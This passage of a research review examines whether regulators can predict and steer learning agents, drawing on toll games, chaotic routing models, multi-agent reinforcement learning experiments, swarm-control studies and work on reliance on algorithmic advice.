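The participants in the toll game raised and lowered tolls as they saw fit, which is the kind of policymaking Lucas warned against. But his remedy would not have helped them, because his argument concerns people who form expectations about the future, and the cars only looked up the current toll and did not forecast the next one. The adaptive devices in the water game fit his argument better because they planned each day around the previous day's prices. Routing software that anticipates tolls would also fit. Lucas's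 critique does not specify how large the effect is in any given case, and Keynesian economists later questioned how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s it explained.

### How well people predict AI systems

Even after an agent stops learning, it can be hard to predict because it has learned an unfamiliar strategy. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The researchers had 119 university students in Switzerland each play 30 rounds and then watch recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI system and 20 by a human player. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75 per cent of the flight, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. The researchers paid for correct guesses and chose the recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

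| Share of correct guesses | AI, successful landings | Human, successful landings | AI, failed landings | Human, failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Students did not know | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Overall, the students correctly predicted the outcome of about 58 per cent of the AI's landings and 67 per cent of the human's. Since 60 per cent of the landings succeeded, someone who answered "success" every time would have done slightly better on the AI than the average student did. The gap appeared whether or not the students knew who was flying, so Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the way the AI flew. The human player tended to steady the ship above the landing pad and descend, while the AI came down outside the flags and slid the ship along the ground between them.

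The students didn't notice the gap and believed they had predicted the AI and the human about equally well. Those who were better at landing the ship were more confident, but no better at predicting others. A regulator who made the same mistake would see no reason to ask for help with the AI.

Other tests of ability may not identify people who predict well either. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025) tested how well people understood other minds, using a range of measures, and had them play rock, paper, scissors against computer opponents or other people. Most of the measures did not predict how well someone played. The exception was recursive thinking, the ability to follow what one person believes about another's beliefs, which was moderately linked to performance.

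The AI in the landing game had finished its training before the test, and the students saw recordings and got no feedback between guesses. The result therefore applies as much to a fleet whose software no longer changes as to one that keeps learning. It explains little about the toll game, where the two types of car differed only in their travel-time estimates.

No published experiment appears to have compared people's predictions of an agent that keeps learning with their predictions of a copy that has stopped learning. Recent work on agents that change in steps comes closest. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent's moves in a simple grid game over five rounds. After each round, the program selected a replacement, the agent from a pre-trained set that best matched the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and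 new agents side by side and decided which to keep.

Solomon and colleagues warned all participants that an update could make the agent worse. When the new agent did perform worse across 18 test boards, participants who saw the two agents on the board they had just corrected identified the better agent only 42.0 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure rose to 72.7 per cent for participants who saw the agents on a board where the agents' scores differed most. The researchers asked participants to choose the better agent, not to predict what it would do next, and the updates resemble new software versions more than continuous learning. The finding would still matter to a toll authority, which might watch a new version on one familiar road and miss that it behaves worse elsewhere.

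People can adjust to an update if they have time. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how users who have learned when to trust a system keep applying that knowledge after the system changes. The joint performance of person and software drops, then gradually returns to its earlier level as the users adjust. Cars that learn continuously might never stay the same long enough for a regulator to adjust, though each change may also be smaller.

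The most encouraging evidence comes from *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), in which 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots in the early, middle and late stages of training. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. The viewers' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose with its real performance and reflected which robot was ahead at each stage. But the toll-game participants with adaptive cars did about as well as chance when asked whether their cars were learning.

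The viewers had a much easier job than people watching cars in traffic. Hilpert and colleagues had told them that the robot was learning, what its task was and what earned it a reward, and the viewers only had to watch. Each robot was also alone, so when it began to behave differently, learning was the obvious explanation. A car may take a new route because it has learned something, or because of a toll, other cars or a new destination.

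## Can learning make the traffic itself unpredictable?

The regulators in the toll game lacked information, such as the cars' travel-time estimates. But even with just two roads, traffic can be so sensitive to small differences that someone who knew every car's learning rule still could not predict which road would be busy in two weeks.

### Two roads and a crowd that learns

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) models a large crowd of drivers who make the same trip every day and choose between two roads. The delay on each road rises in proportion to its traffic. At the end of each day, every driver knows the delay on both roads and shifts towards the faster one.

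The drivers learn by a standard method called multiplicative weights update. Each road has a weight, and a driver chooses a road with probability proportional to its weight. Every unit of delay on a road then cuts its weight by a fraction ε, the learning rate. With ε = 0.1, a road with one unit of delay keeps 90 per cent of its weight and a road with two units keeps 81 per cent.

Because all the drivers learn in the same way, a single number describes the traffic: the share x of drivers on road one. The next day's share is

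x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b)))

where b is the share on road one at equilibrium. The number a measures how strongly the whole crowd reacts to a difference in delay. It equals N·ln(1/(1 − ε)), where N is the total demand, so it rises with both the traffic and the learning rate. (In the toll game, a stood for something else, the weight a car gave to its earlier trips.)

The formula multiplies the odds of taking road one by exp(−a(x − b)). Suppose the roads are identical, so that b = 0.5, and 60 per cent of the drivers start on road one. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. If a = 4, the multiplier is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. After one day, the odds are almost exactly 1 and the share of drivers on road one is 0.501, which is practically equilibrium.

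If a = 10, the multiplier is about 0.37 and the share drops to 0.356. Too many drivers have left road one, so drivers switch back the next day and the share rises to 0.700, then falls to 0.240. The swings keep growing until the share alternates between about 0.145 and 0.855.

Near the equilibrium, each day multiplies a small deviation by 1 − a·b(1 − b). For identical roads, this factor is 0 when a = 4 and −1.5 when a = 10, so at a = 10 the deviation switches direction and grows by half each day. The equilibrium becomes unstable when the factor drops below −1, which happens when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). That threshold is 8 for an even split, about 9.5 for a 70:30 split and about 22 for a 90:10 split. A network like Pigou's, where nearly everyone takes the same road at equilibrium, therefore stays stable under a stronger reaction.

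For an even split, the critical demand is about 76 if ε = 0.1 and about 796 if ε = 0.01, so learning ten times more slowly lets the roads carry about ten times as much traffic before the equilibrium becomes unstable. Both figures assume that each extra car adds half a unit of delay to its road, so they are not counts of real cars. If the unit is a minute, each extra car delays the others on its road by 30 seconds. If each car added 0.3 seconds instead, the critical demand at ε = 0.1 would be about 7,600 cars.

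### Cycles and chaos

Chotibut and colleagues proved that the outcome above the threshold depends on whether the equilibrium split is even. With an even split, the traffic settles into a two-day cycle from almost any starting point. It no longer settles at the equilibrium, but it is easy to forecast because today's busy road will be quiet tomorrow. With an uneven split, the traffic also starts to cycle when a passes the threshold, but it becomes chaotic once a is high enough.

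Their definition of chaos, from the mathematicians Li and Yorke, requires an uncountably large set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but keep separating. They also proved that the number of distinguishable histories grows exponentially with time. If an observer recorded each day only as "near equilibrium", "road one too full" or "road two too full", the number of possible sequences would multiply as the record got longer.

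*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) plots a chaotic case with b = 0.4 and a = 35. The table shows the formula's results in that case for two crowds that initially differ by one driver in a thousand.

| Days later | Share on road one, starting from 20.0% | Share on road one, starting from 20.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| 6 | 14.6% | 15.9% |
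| 9 | 53.7% | 45.4% |
| 13 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| 15 | 28.5% | 96.7% |

If an authority knew the rule exactly but measured the starting share with an error of 0.1 percentage points, it could forecast the first week well. But by day 15 it might expect a fairly quiet road and find nearly all the traffic there. Because the error in this example grows tenfold about every five days, measuring ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about five days.

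The theorem proves that chaos is possible in a very simple network, but not that every uneven network with a high a behaves this way. The chaotic set of starting points can be uncountable and still so thin that a typical crowd never lands on it. Bielawski and colleagues' computed maps include regions where the traffic settles into a repeating cycle of three, five or more days. A crowd in such a region could be easy to forecast after a while, even if the formula meets the definition of chaos. The evidence that typical traffic is chaotic at particular values comes from computation rather than the proof.

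### What a regulator can still forecast

The long-run average remains predictable. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average share on road one always converges to b, whether the traffic settles, cycles or becomes chaotic. In the chaotic example, the crowd that started at 20.0 per cent averages 39.9 per cent over its first 15 days, against an equilibrium of 40. The average converges because the odds of taking road one depend on the sum of all past gaps between x and b. Since the odds stay within limits, the gaps have to cancel out over time.

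A regulator who knows b can therefore forecast how many cars will use each road over a year. That may be enough to plan maintenance or estimate revenue from a fixed toll, but it is not enough to tell a commuter how long tomorrow's trip will take.

Averages can also hide serious congestion. In this model the equilibrium is the best possible split, so the price of anarchy is 1 and any extra delay comes from the swings. The ratio of total delay to the lowest possible total is 1 + Var(x)/[b(1 − b)]. For identical roads with a = 10, the two-day cycle raises this ratio to about 1.5. As a grows further, the ratio approaches 2, with almost everyone taking one road one day and the other the next. Monthly traffic counts would still average 50:50, so an authority that looked only at those counts would miss the congestion.

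The same mathematics applies if one road has a fixed extra cost, such as a constant toll. Suppose the two roads are identical, demand is 100, and drivers treat a toll on road one as 10 units of delay. The equilibrium share of drivers on that road falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and so does the long-run average. The toll changes the average exactly as the regulator planned, even if daily traffic never settles.

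But the toll can make daily traffic harder to forecast. Without the toll, traffic at a = 35 would alternate in a regular two-day cycle. The toll moves b from 0.5 to 0.4, which is the chaotic case in the table. So a regulator could hit the target for average use while making a regular pattern irregular. This follows from the formula, and nobody has observed it on a real road.

### Drivers who forget

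In the model so far, a delay from a year ago counts as much as yesterday's. Bielawski and colleagues added a discount factor σ, which reduces the influence of all past delays by the same fraction each day. Drivers weigh all past delays equally at σ = 0 and consider only the latest day's at σ = 1. Experiments with repeated games have found that people discount the past, though the amount varies widely from game to game.

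Forgetting can replace chaos with a two-day cycle. If the crowd reacts strongly enough, this happens whenever b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). That range is about 0.43 to 0.57 when σ = 0.25, and one third to two thirds when σ = 0.5. The chaotic example has b = 0.4, which falls only in the second range. If its drivers discount the past by half each day, the share on road one alternates between almost zero and about 99 per cent.

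The regulator can now forecast each day's traffic, but delays are no lower. Total delay in this cycle is about 2.1 times the lowest possible, compared with about 1.8 times over the first 15 days of the chaotic example. Road one carries close to 50 per cent of the traffic on average, although its equilibrium share is near 40 per cent. The guarantee about averages covers only drivers who do not discount the past, so a regulator who relied on it here would misjudge how much traffic each road carries.

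Forgetting also makes the equilibrium unstable at lower values of a. For identical roads, the threshold is 4(2 − σ), which falls from 8 with full memory to 6 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 1. With full memory, the equilibrium can be stable at any given a if the roads are uneven enough. But Bielawski and colleagues proved that with any discounting, no equilibrium split is stable once a is high enough.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the chaos result to a broad family of learning rules that balance past travel times against a penalty for abrupt changes. Under some of these rules, traffic on the same two roads can either settle into a stable equilibrium or become chaotic, depending on how it is initially split between them. A regulator might watch such a network recover from many small disturbances and conclude that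 it is safe. A road closure could then push the traffic far enough from equilibrium that it does not return.

### How much depends on everyone reacting at once?

Chotibut and colleagues attribute the instability to drivers acting in unison. All the drivers see the same crowded road and respond on the same day, so a correction that would be sensible for one driver is too large when they all make it. The researchers extended their results to networks with more routes, steeper delay curves and drivers who are not all alike.

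The share of drivers who react at the same time matters more. Suppose a randomly chosen share p of drivers revise their choices each day in response to that day's delays. A small deviation is then multiplied by 1 − p·a·b(1 − b) from one day to the next, and the threshold for a rises to 2/(p·b(1 − b)). On identical roads with a = 10, the equilibrium is unstable only if more than 80 per cent of drivers revise on the same day. If half of them do, each deviation shrinks to a quarter of its size by the next day.

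Staggering the revisions therefore raises the threshold without removing it. If a tenth of the drivers revise each day, the threshold for identical roads rises from 8 to 80, but ten times as many drivers would cancel that increase. The calculation also covers only small deviations, so it does not rule out cycles or chaos that start far from equilibrium.

The adaptive cars in the toll game were more like this staggered crowd than the original one, because they updated their estimates at different times and rates. However, a toll change still reached all of them at once. Shen and colleagues reported no chaos in their traffic, and the two-road theorem is no reason to assume there was any.

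With constant demand, a learning rate that shrinks over time would eventually make the crowd react weakly enough to settle, but Chotibut and colleagues argue that growth in traffic can cancel this benefit. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√n after n days, demand that grows in proportion to √n can keep the traffic chaotic for ever. This objection is weak for an established city, because demand would have to rise tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000. Their stronger objection is that, with many drivers, the crowd may take impractically long to settle even if demand stays constant.

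### Simulations with rerouting and learning cars

The mathematical model leaves out most of what happens on a real network, such as queues at junctions and cars that leave at different times. Simulations can include these details, but they can't prove general results.

*Smart agents and non-predictability*, a section of a 2004 textbook draft hosted by TU Berlin, describes a simulation in which some travellers can change route during a trip. As their share rose from zero to 40 per cent, average travel time fell. Beyond 40 per cent, average travel time rose and the results varied more from run to run. At high shares, the network switched between congested and uncongested outcomes.

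The runs at each level differed only in the random numbers the computer used. The travellers' rule stayed the same, so the unpredictability did not come from ignorance of it. But five runs at each level are too few to measure the spread accurately, and the draft names neither the network nor the rerouting method, so the 40 per cent figure should not serve as a general limit.

The draft also gives an example where the cause is easier to see. If 2,000 people want to reach the city centre at 8 a.m. and the roads can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour, their arrivals must spread over an hour. Someone who leaves slightly earlier can get ahead of much of the crowd, so a small change in departure time can produce a large change in arrival time. Another study cited in the draft used road pricing to push traffic towards the best possible pattern. Performance improved on average but became more variable,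 which is worse overall for someone catching a flight, who must plan for the slowest likely trip.

A car can reroute during a trip by reacting to current conditions, without learning anything. The 2025 experiments by Psarou and colleagues tested learning more directly, on the two-road network with 22 drivers described earlier. One road is shorter, but its traffic has to give way where the roads meet. The simulated human drivers had 200 days to settle into one of the two equilibria, with everyone on the short road or everyone on the long one. The researchers then replaced some of them with cars that used reinforcement learning to reduce their own travel times.

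The researchers tested seven learning methods. In three of them (IPPO, IQL and ISAC), each car learned alone. In the other four, the cars shared information while learning but later chose their routes separately. Every method quickly found the best route when one driver was replaced with a learning car, but most failed when ten were replaced, even after 8,000 simulated days, or almost 22 years of commuting. The table gives the average travel time of all 22 vehicles after training.

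| Learning method | Seconds, starting with everyone on the short road | Seconds, starting with everyone on the long road |
|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| MAPPO | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| IPPO | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| QMIX | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| VDN | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| IQL | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| MASAC | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| ISAC | 71.8 | 70.6 |

Only MAPPO and IPPO converged. They needed about 1,000 days to reproduce the slower equilibrium and much longer to reproduce the faster one. In tests with fewer learning cars, problems began at three to five cars.

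Psarou and colleagues conclude that failed learning lengthened travel times for everyone, but their figures support this only for traffic that started on the short road. In traffic that started on the long road, the 12 remaining human drivers took 60 to 61 seconds with the methods that failed, slightly less than the 62.5 seconds when the cars learned successfully. Only the learning cars were slower, taking 78 to 84 seconds instead of 70.

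These failures also differ from the swings in the two-road formula. The cars that did not converge split their choices roughly evenly and performed about as well as if they had chosen at random. If ten such cars choose independently, usually between three and seven will take a given road. With 1,000 cars, the number will usually be between about 484 and 516, so the share on each road becomes easier to forecast as the fleet grows, even if no individual car is predictable. In the model of Chotibut and colleagues, by contrast, the errors on any given day are all in the same direction, so a larger crowd makes the swings worse. The experiments show that cars learning at the same time can fail to find a good route, but they do not show that a large fleet of them would make traffic unpredictable.

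Human drivers who adapt can also change the result. In another test, human drivers switched to the other road with a probability of 10 per cent. MAPPO and IPPO still converged, but traffic that had started at the faster equilibrium ended up at the slower one, with average travel times of 70 to 72 seconds. A regulator who checked only whether the cars had settled would miss this slowdown.

Training the cars under central control did not reliably help. When everyone started on the short road, it gave an average of 75.2 seconds, worse than any of the methods in the table. For the other starting point, one result is 39.5 seconds, well below the 53.1 seconds that the researchers treat as the best possible average. The last two figures cannot both be right as described, so the centralised results need checking before anyone relies on them.

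### When variation keeps traffic stable

Adaptation can also make traffic steadier. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers adjust the gap to the car in front. In measurements from 25 human drivers following one another along a straight highway in Hefei, China, small changes in speed died out along the line of cars. In a simulation of a similar line with adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a set distance from the car ahead, small changes grew into waves of stopping and starting.

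In the calmest scenario, the human drivers and the simulated cars averaged almost the same speed, about 28 km/h. But the standard deviation was 5.9 km/h for the human drivers and 31.4 km/h for the simulated cars, which spent more than a third of the time nearly stationary. The researchers estimated that the simulated cars used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel, depending on the scenario.

Adaptive cruise control does not learn, despite its name. The simulated cars all followed one fixed rule, keeping a gap proportional to their speed. People kept more variable gaps, and above roughly 24 km/h their largest gaps grew faster with speed than the simulated cars' gaps did. A driver with room to spare can respond to a slight slowdown ahead without braking hard, so the disturbance is smaller when it reaches the car behind. Zhou and colleagues call this a plausible mechanism.

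Their comparison does not show that variability is the cause, because people and cruise control also differ in other ways. They also compared real drivers with a simulation based on one calibrated model. The simulated cars had a typical (root-mean-square) acceleration of 6.2 m/s² in the calmest scenario and 8.5 m/s² in another, about what a car achieves in emergency braking. Real traffic would not drive like that for long, so the size of the difference is doubtful, though its direction is more credible because field tests cited by Zhou and colleagues found that several commercial cruise-control systems amplify disturbances. Human drivers do not always damp disturbances either, and have produced stop-and-go waves in experiments on ring roads.

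These results concern reactions within seconds on a single lane, so a toll authority cannot use them to predict whether cars that learn routes over weeks will settle into a stable pattern. They do suggest that fixed rules are not enough to make traffic predictable, because cars that all follow the same unchanging rule can amplify a disturbance, much as the drivers in the two-road model overshoot when they all correct at once. To test whether variability helps, researchers could give the simulated cruise-control cars gaps that vary as people's do and see whether the waves disappear. A similar test for route choice would keep the learning rule the same and vary only how many cars revise their routes on the same day.

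## Do more power or better forecasts help the regulator?

Shen and colleagues used the toll game to test whether more power to change the tolls, or a computer forecast of where the next jam will form, would help a regulator who struggles to predict the traffic. With adaptive cars, neither made a significant difference. With simple cars, throughput was lower when the regulator had unlimited power than when it had limited power, and adding a forecast to limited power seemed to lower throughput too.

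### More interventions, less observation

Shen and colleagues propose, as their second principle, that a regulator typically needs more regulatory power to understand adaptive cars. Because the cars' response also depends on earlier tolls, the regulator has to try the same change after different toll histories, and each trial uses some of the available power.

According to their third principle, however, more power tends to reduce the time a regulator spends modelling the cars, because the regulator also has to decide what to do and then do it. A regulator who can change any toll at any moment has more options to compare and more changes to make, which leaves less time to watch what happens.

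The toll budget in the car game illustrates both principles. Participants received $0.007 a second, so raising one toll from $0.50 to the maximum of $0.99 used up 70 seconds of income. A participant who had just spent all the available money could do little until more came in. Over the whole game, the budget paid for 22 changes of that size, or about three for each of the seven roads.

The same budget limited how much a participant could find out. Testing a road by raising its toll ten cents and later lowering it costs 20 cents, so the game's $10.80 pays for 54 tests, or seven or eight per road. That might be enough to learn roughly how simple cars respond to each toll. With adaptive cars, 54 tests would cover few of the possible histories. Lifting the limit would allow more tests but remove the enforced pauses, so whoever decides how much power to grant faces a dilemma.

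The dilemma may have been mild in this game. A participant who watched for a minute after every ten-cent change would make only 25 changes and spend $2.50, less than a quarter of the budget. Time would limit someone that patient more than the budget would, so extra power would help little. The budget mattered most to people who made large changes or adjusted several roads at once. It also didn't force participants to pause, because it capped the total size of the changes and not their number. A participant could have spent the income on a one-cent change every second and a half.

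A participant with unlimited power could have made the same toll changes as one with limited power, so any harm must come from how people use the extra power. Shen and colleagues found that people with unlimited power adjusted tolls much more, and concluded that many of them kept making changes without giving the cars time to respond. The researchers thought the extra changes might have been justified with adaptive cars but were unnecessary with simple ones.

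They did not measure how long anyone spent observing, so the evidence that more power led people to model the cars less comes from the questionnaire. Across both types of car, 15 of the 24 people with limited power knew whether their cars were learning, compared with 7 of the 24 with unlimited power (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.04). But nearly all of that gap comes from people with simple cars. Among people with adaptive cars, the unlimited-power group gave only one fewer correct answer than the limited-power group on each of the two questions. The third principle therefore has some support for simple cars, but almost none for the adaptive cars that create the dilemma.

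### Why waiting can help

The idea that people should wait for machines to settle comes from research on robot swarms. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for the property that a system does better if the human waits before intervening again. The older term neglect tolerance refers to how long a robot can go without attention before its performance suffers.

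A companion paper, *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-one people from the Pittsburgh area guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

The participants' main command gave the whole swarm a new heading. Each robot received this heading with a random error and then, every two seconds, replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'. The robots therefore set off in different directions and took several rounds of averaging to align. Each new command introduced new errors and restarted the process.

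Each participant did the task three times: once without delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Average number of commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

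The connectivity score measures how well the robots were linked to their neighbours. When people had to wait 20 seconds to see the effect of a command, they gave fewer commands and the score was higher (p < 0.001). Walker and colleagues consider this strong support for neglect benevolence. But the same people did worse at the task, finding fewer targets with the delay than without it (p = 0.021).

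The delay also meant that participants always saw old information, which could have hidden a benefit from waiting. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to limit how often people can intervene without delaying what they see. The toll budget did roughly that, and with simple cars the limited group did better than the unlimited one.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence and proves that it exists for a class of linear dynamical systems, in which the rate of change is a linear function of the current state. The paper also provides an algorithm for calculating the best moment to intervene.

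Waiting can help in such a system, but only if the operator has a good idea of when to intervene. Suppose a single robot slows down as it approaches its goal, so that its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance in metres. It is 20 metres from its goal when the operator decides that it should stop halfway there instead. If the operator redirects it immediately, it takes about 46 seconds to get within ten centimetres of the new goal. If the operator lets it continue towards the old goal, it reaches the halfway point after about seven seconds, and a command at that moment stops it in the right place. But if the operator waits 20 seconds, the robot has to come back more than seven metres, and the whole manoeuvre takes about 63 seconds.

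The 2014 paper describes people as limited in their ability to estimate the best moment, and suggests that software could calculate it. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) reported a more encouraging result in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*. They had people redirect a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. People learned to approximate the best timing, and could do better with displays that showed the consensus variables, the quantities the robots were bringing into agreement. In Walker's swarm, these would be the headings.

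All these swarms followed fixed rules, so neglect benevolence does not require learning. Waiting also makes sense with simple cars, which respond to a new toll only when they finish their current trip and choose again. With adaptive cars, the right waiting time is longer and harder to learn, because it depends on what the cars have already experienced. There may also be no steady state to wait for, as in the two-road model, where traffic never settles.

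### When people need more influence

A regulator with poor information may need to intervene more to get better information. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) tested how information and influence interact. Crandall had also worked on the toll experiments. Thirty-six people supervised 100 simulated robots, which searched for the best of several sites by following rules based on how honeybees choose a nest. Participants attracted robots to a place by putting a beacon there.

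One group could have eight beacons active at a time, and another only one. A third group was also limited to one beacon, and software limited how many robots could follow it until earlier robots had returned. Everyone played with three maps. One was accurate, one left out some sites, including the best, and one showed wrong ratings for most or all of the sites. The table gives the number of games out of 12 in which the swarm chose the best site.

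| Participants' influence | Accurate map | Sites missing | Wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| One beacon with automatic limit | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Without human input, the swarm chose the best site about 34 per cent of the time. People with eight beacons did best when the map was wrong or incomplete. They explored more and were more likely to check the information on the screen, which fits the second principle. With an accurate map, they had less to discover, and in four of the 12 games their swarm failed to choose a site in time. Continual use of beacons could stop the robots from reaching agreement, which fits the idea that spare power can do harm.

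The effect of influence depended significantly on the quality of the information (p = 0.024), but no direct comparison of eight beacons with one on the same map was significant. The experiment therefore does not show how much influence is best for any particular map.

The automatic limit suggests that a control for regulators may work well in simulation but poorly with real people. Before the experiment, Ashcraft and colleagues tested the limit with two computer programs acting as the operator. The swarm chose the best site in 104 of 180 games with the limit, compared with 71 with eight beacons and 69 with one. With real people, the limit produced the lowest total of the three, 18 out of 36. It seems to have given them too little influence to push the swarm towards a decision when it was stuck between two similar sites.

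### A forecast of the next jam

If the regulator's problem is poor prediction, software that predicts the traffic might help. Shen and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, with 48 new participants whose average age was 28. They repeated the toll game with the same two types of car and two levels of power, and again assigned 12 people to each combination. This time, everyone had a warning system.

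The system estimated what share of cars took each road at each node. It combined those shares with the current traffic to simulate the next 20 seconds. Its predictions of how traffic would change were right about 80 per cent of the time. A road turned red on the screen if the forecast put it over capacity at any point, and yellow if the forecast was 75 to 100 per cent of capacity.

The warnings had little effect on throughput in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, simple cars under limited power, throughput was significantly lower than in the first experiment (p = 0.019), with a large drop of about one standard deviation.

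The researchers asked the same two questions as before. The table compares how many of the 12 people in each group answered correctly with warnings to how many did in the first experiment, which had no warnings.

| Group | Named the preferred node | Knew whether the cars were learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cars, limited power | 3, against 9 | 6, against 8 |
| Simple cars, unlimited power | 5, against 7 | 3, against 1 |
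| Adaptive cars, limited power | 7, against 6 | 9, against 7 |
| Adaptive cars, unlimited power | 5, against 5 | 8, against 6 |

In the group whose throughput fell, only three people knew which node most cars preferred, the number expected from guessing. Shen and colleagues suggest that some participants relied on the warnings to see where congestion would occur and never learned how the cars behaved. When a road turned red, participants who did not understand the cause did not know which toll to change, or by how much.

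This explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The comparison group came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play with or without warnings, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also tested four conditions, and the p-value of 0.019 is above the threshold of 0.0125 that a Bonferroni correction would set (the usual 0.05 divided by four tests).

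Chance may also have exaggerated the contrast. The people who regulated simple cars with limited power had the best results in the first experiment, and the best group in any experiment has often had some luck. A new group would probably have scored somewhat lower even without warnings. It would probably also have given fewer correct answers about the preferred node, since nine was the highest count in that experiment. The fall from nine to three has a p-value of about 0.04 by Fisher's exact test, which is also not significant after correction for four comparisons.

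The results give no reason to think that the forecast warnings worsened people's understanding of adaptive cars. With warnings, 12 of 24 people named the preferred node, compared with 11 of 24 without them. The number who recognised that the cars were learning rose from 13 to 17. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### What the warnings left out

The choice of colours may have contributed to the drop in throughput. Under the game's speed formula, traffic flow is highest with about 32 cars on a road with a capacity of 40, 51 on a road with a capacity of 60, and 65 on a road with a capacity of 75. These figures are all between 75 and 100 per cent of capacity, so a road with the best possible flow would turn yellow. A participant who kept every road below the yellow range would lose between 4 and 8 per cent of that flow, depending on the road.

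This could have mattered most with simple cars under limited power, because that traffic was already flowing well. Shen and colleagues do not report how participants reacted to yellow roads, so it remains a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by repeating the experiment with only the red warnings.

The forecast also seems not to have shown what regulators needed to know, which was what would happen after a toll change. The simulation used the shares of cars that took each road, so it showed what would happen if drivers' choices stayed much the same. Such a forecast could be right about the next jam four times out of five without helping anyone choose a toll that would prevent it.

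The predictive display in the swarm experiment was designed to compensate for delay. Its users saw robot positions that were ten seconds old, and their commands took another ten seconds to arrive. The display used each robot's last known heading and speed to calculate where it would be when a command arrived. Walker and colleagues conclude that this removed the harm caused by the delay, since people with the display found almost as many targets as people without any delay. They do not report a direct comparison between the two delayed conditions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the display did give its users information they lacked, whereas participants in the toll game could already see how full every road was and could spot many approaching jams themselves.

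### Do people learn to reject bad advice?

Even a forecast that answers the right question will sometimes be wrong, and the regulator has to notice when it is. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, expresses doubt that people can do this reliably. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

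The article does not name the experiment, but its description matches *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), later revised as *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025). The full results are more mixed than the article's account of them.

Biermann and colleagues recruited 1,565 people online and showed each 16 images containing between 942 and 3,084 dots. Participants guessed the number of dots, saw an algorithm's estimate and then revised their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and assumed that the rest of the image was equally dense. Most images had more dots in the middle, so the algorithm's estimates were far too low.

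One group of participants saw which areas the algorithm had sampled and read how it used them. A second group learned the correct number after each round. A third received both kinds of help, and a fourth received neither.

| Help given | Reliance on the algorithm, compared with no help | Accuracy of revised guesses, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Lower | No better, possibly worse |
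| Correct answer after each round | Slightly lower | Better |
| Both | Lowest | No significant difference |

People who received the explanation did move away from the poor advice, contrary to what the article implies, but their guesses didn't get any better. The 2022 version reported that the explanation made people less accurate. The 2025 version is more cautious because the harm shrinks considerably when the analysis leaves out implausibly low guesses.

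Biermann and colleagues suggest that people could detect the bias but had no better estimate to replace it with. The algorithm was wrong, but in 13 of the 16 rounds it was more accurate than the average participant who had seen the explanation. Rejecting flawed advice helps only if the person has a better alternative. The regulators in the toll game may have had the opposite problem, because their forecast was usually right but they had no clear idea how to respond to it.

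Seeing the correct answers helped participants, perhaps because it gave them a reference point rather than an understanding of the algorithm. A participant who knew that the last image contained 2,000 dots could judge whether the next one looked fuller or emptier, and the researchers found signs that people did this. A toll regulator could similarly compare today's traffic with traffic on the last day that had the same tolls, but adaptive cars might respond differently even under identical conditions.

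In another version of the experiment, the algorithm's estimates were accurate or poor depending on how the dots were spread. Participants received the explanation and the correct answers, and they followed the algorithm more closely when it was accurate. This suggests that people can learn when to trust a forecast if its errors have a visible cause. But the algorithm never changed during the experiment. If the cars keep learning, the conditions under which a traffic forecast fails may change.

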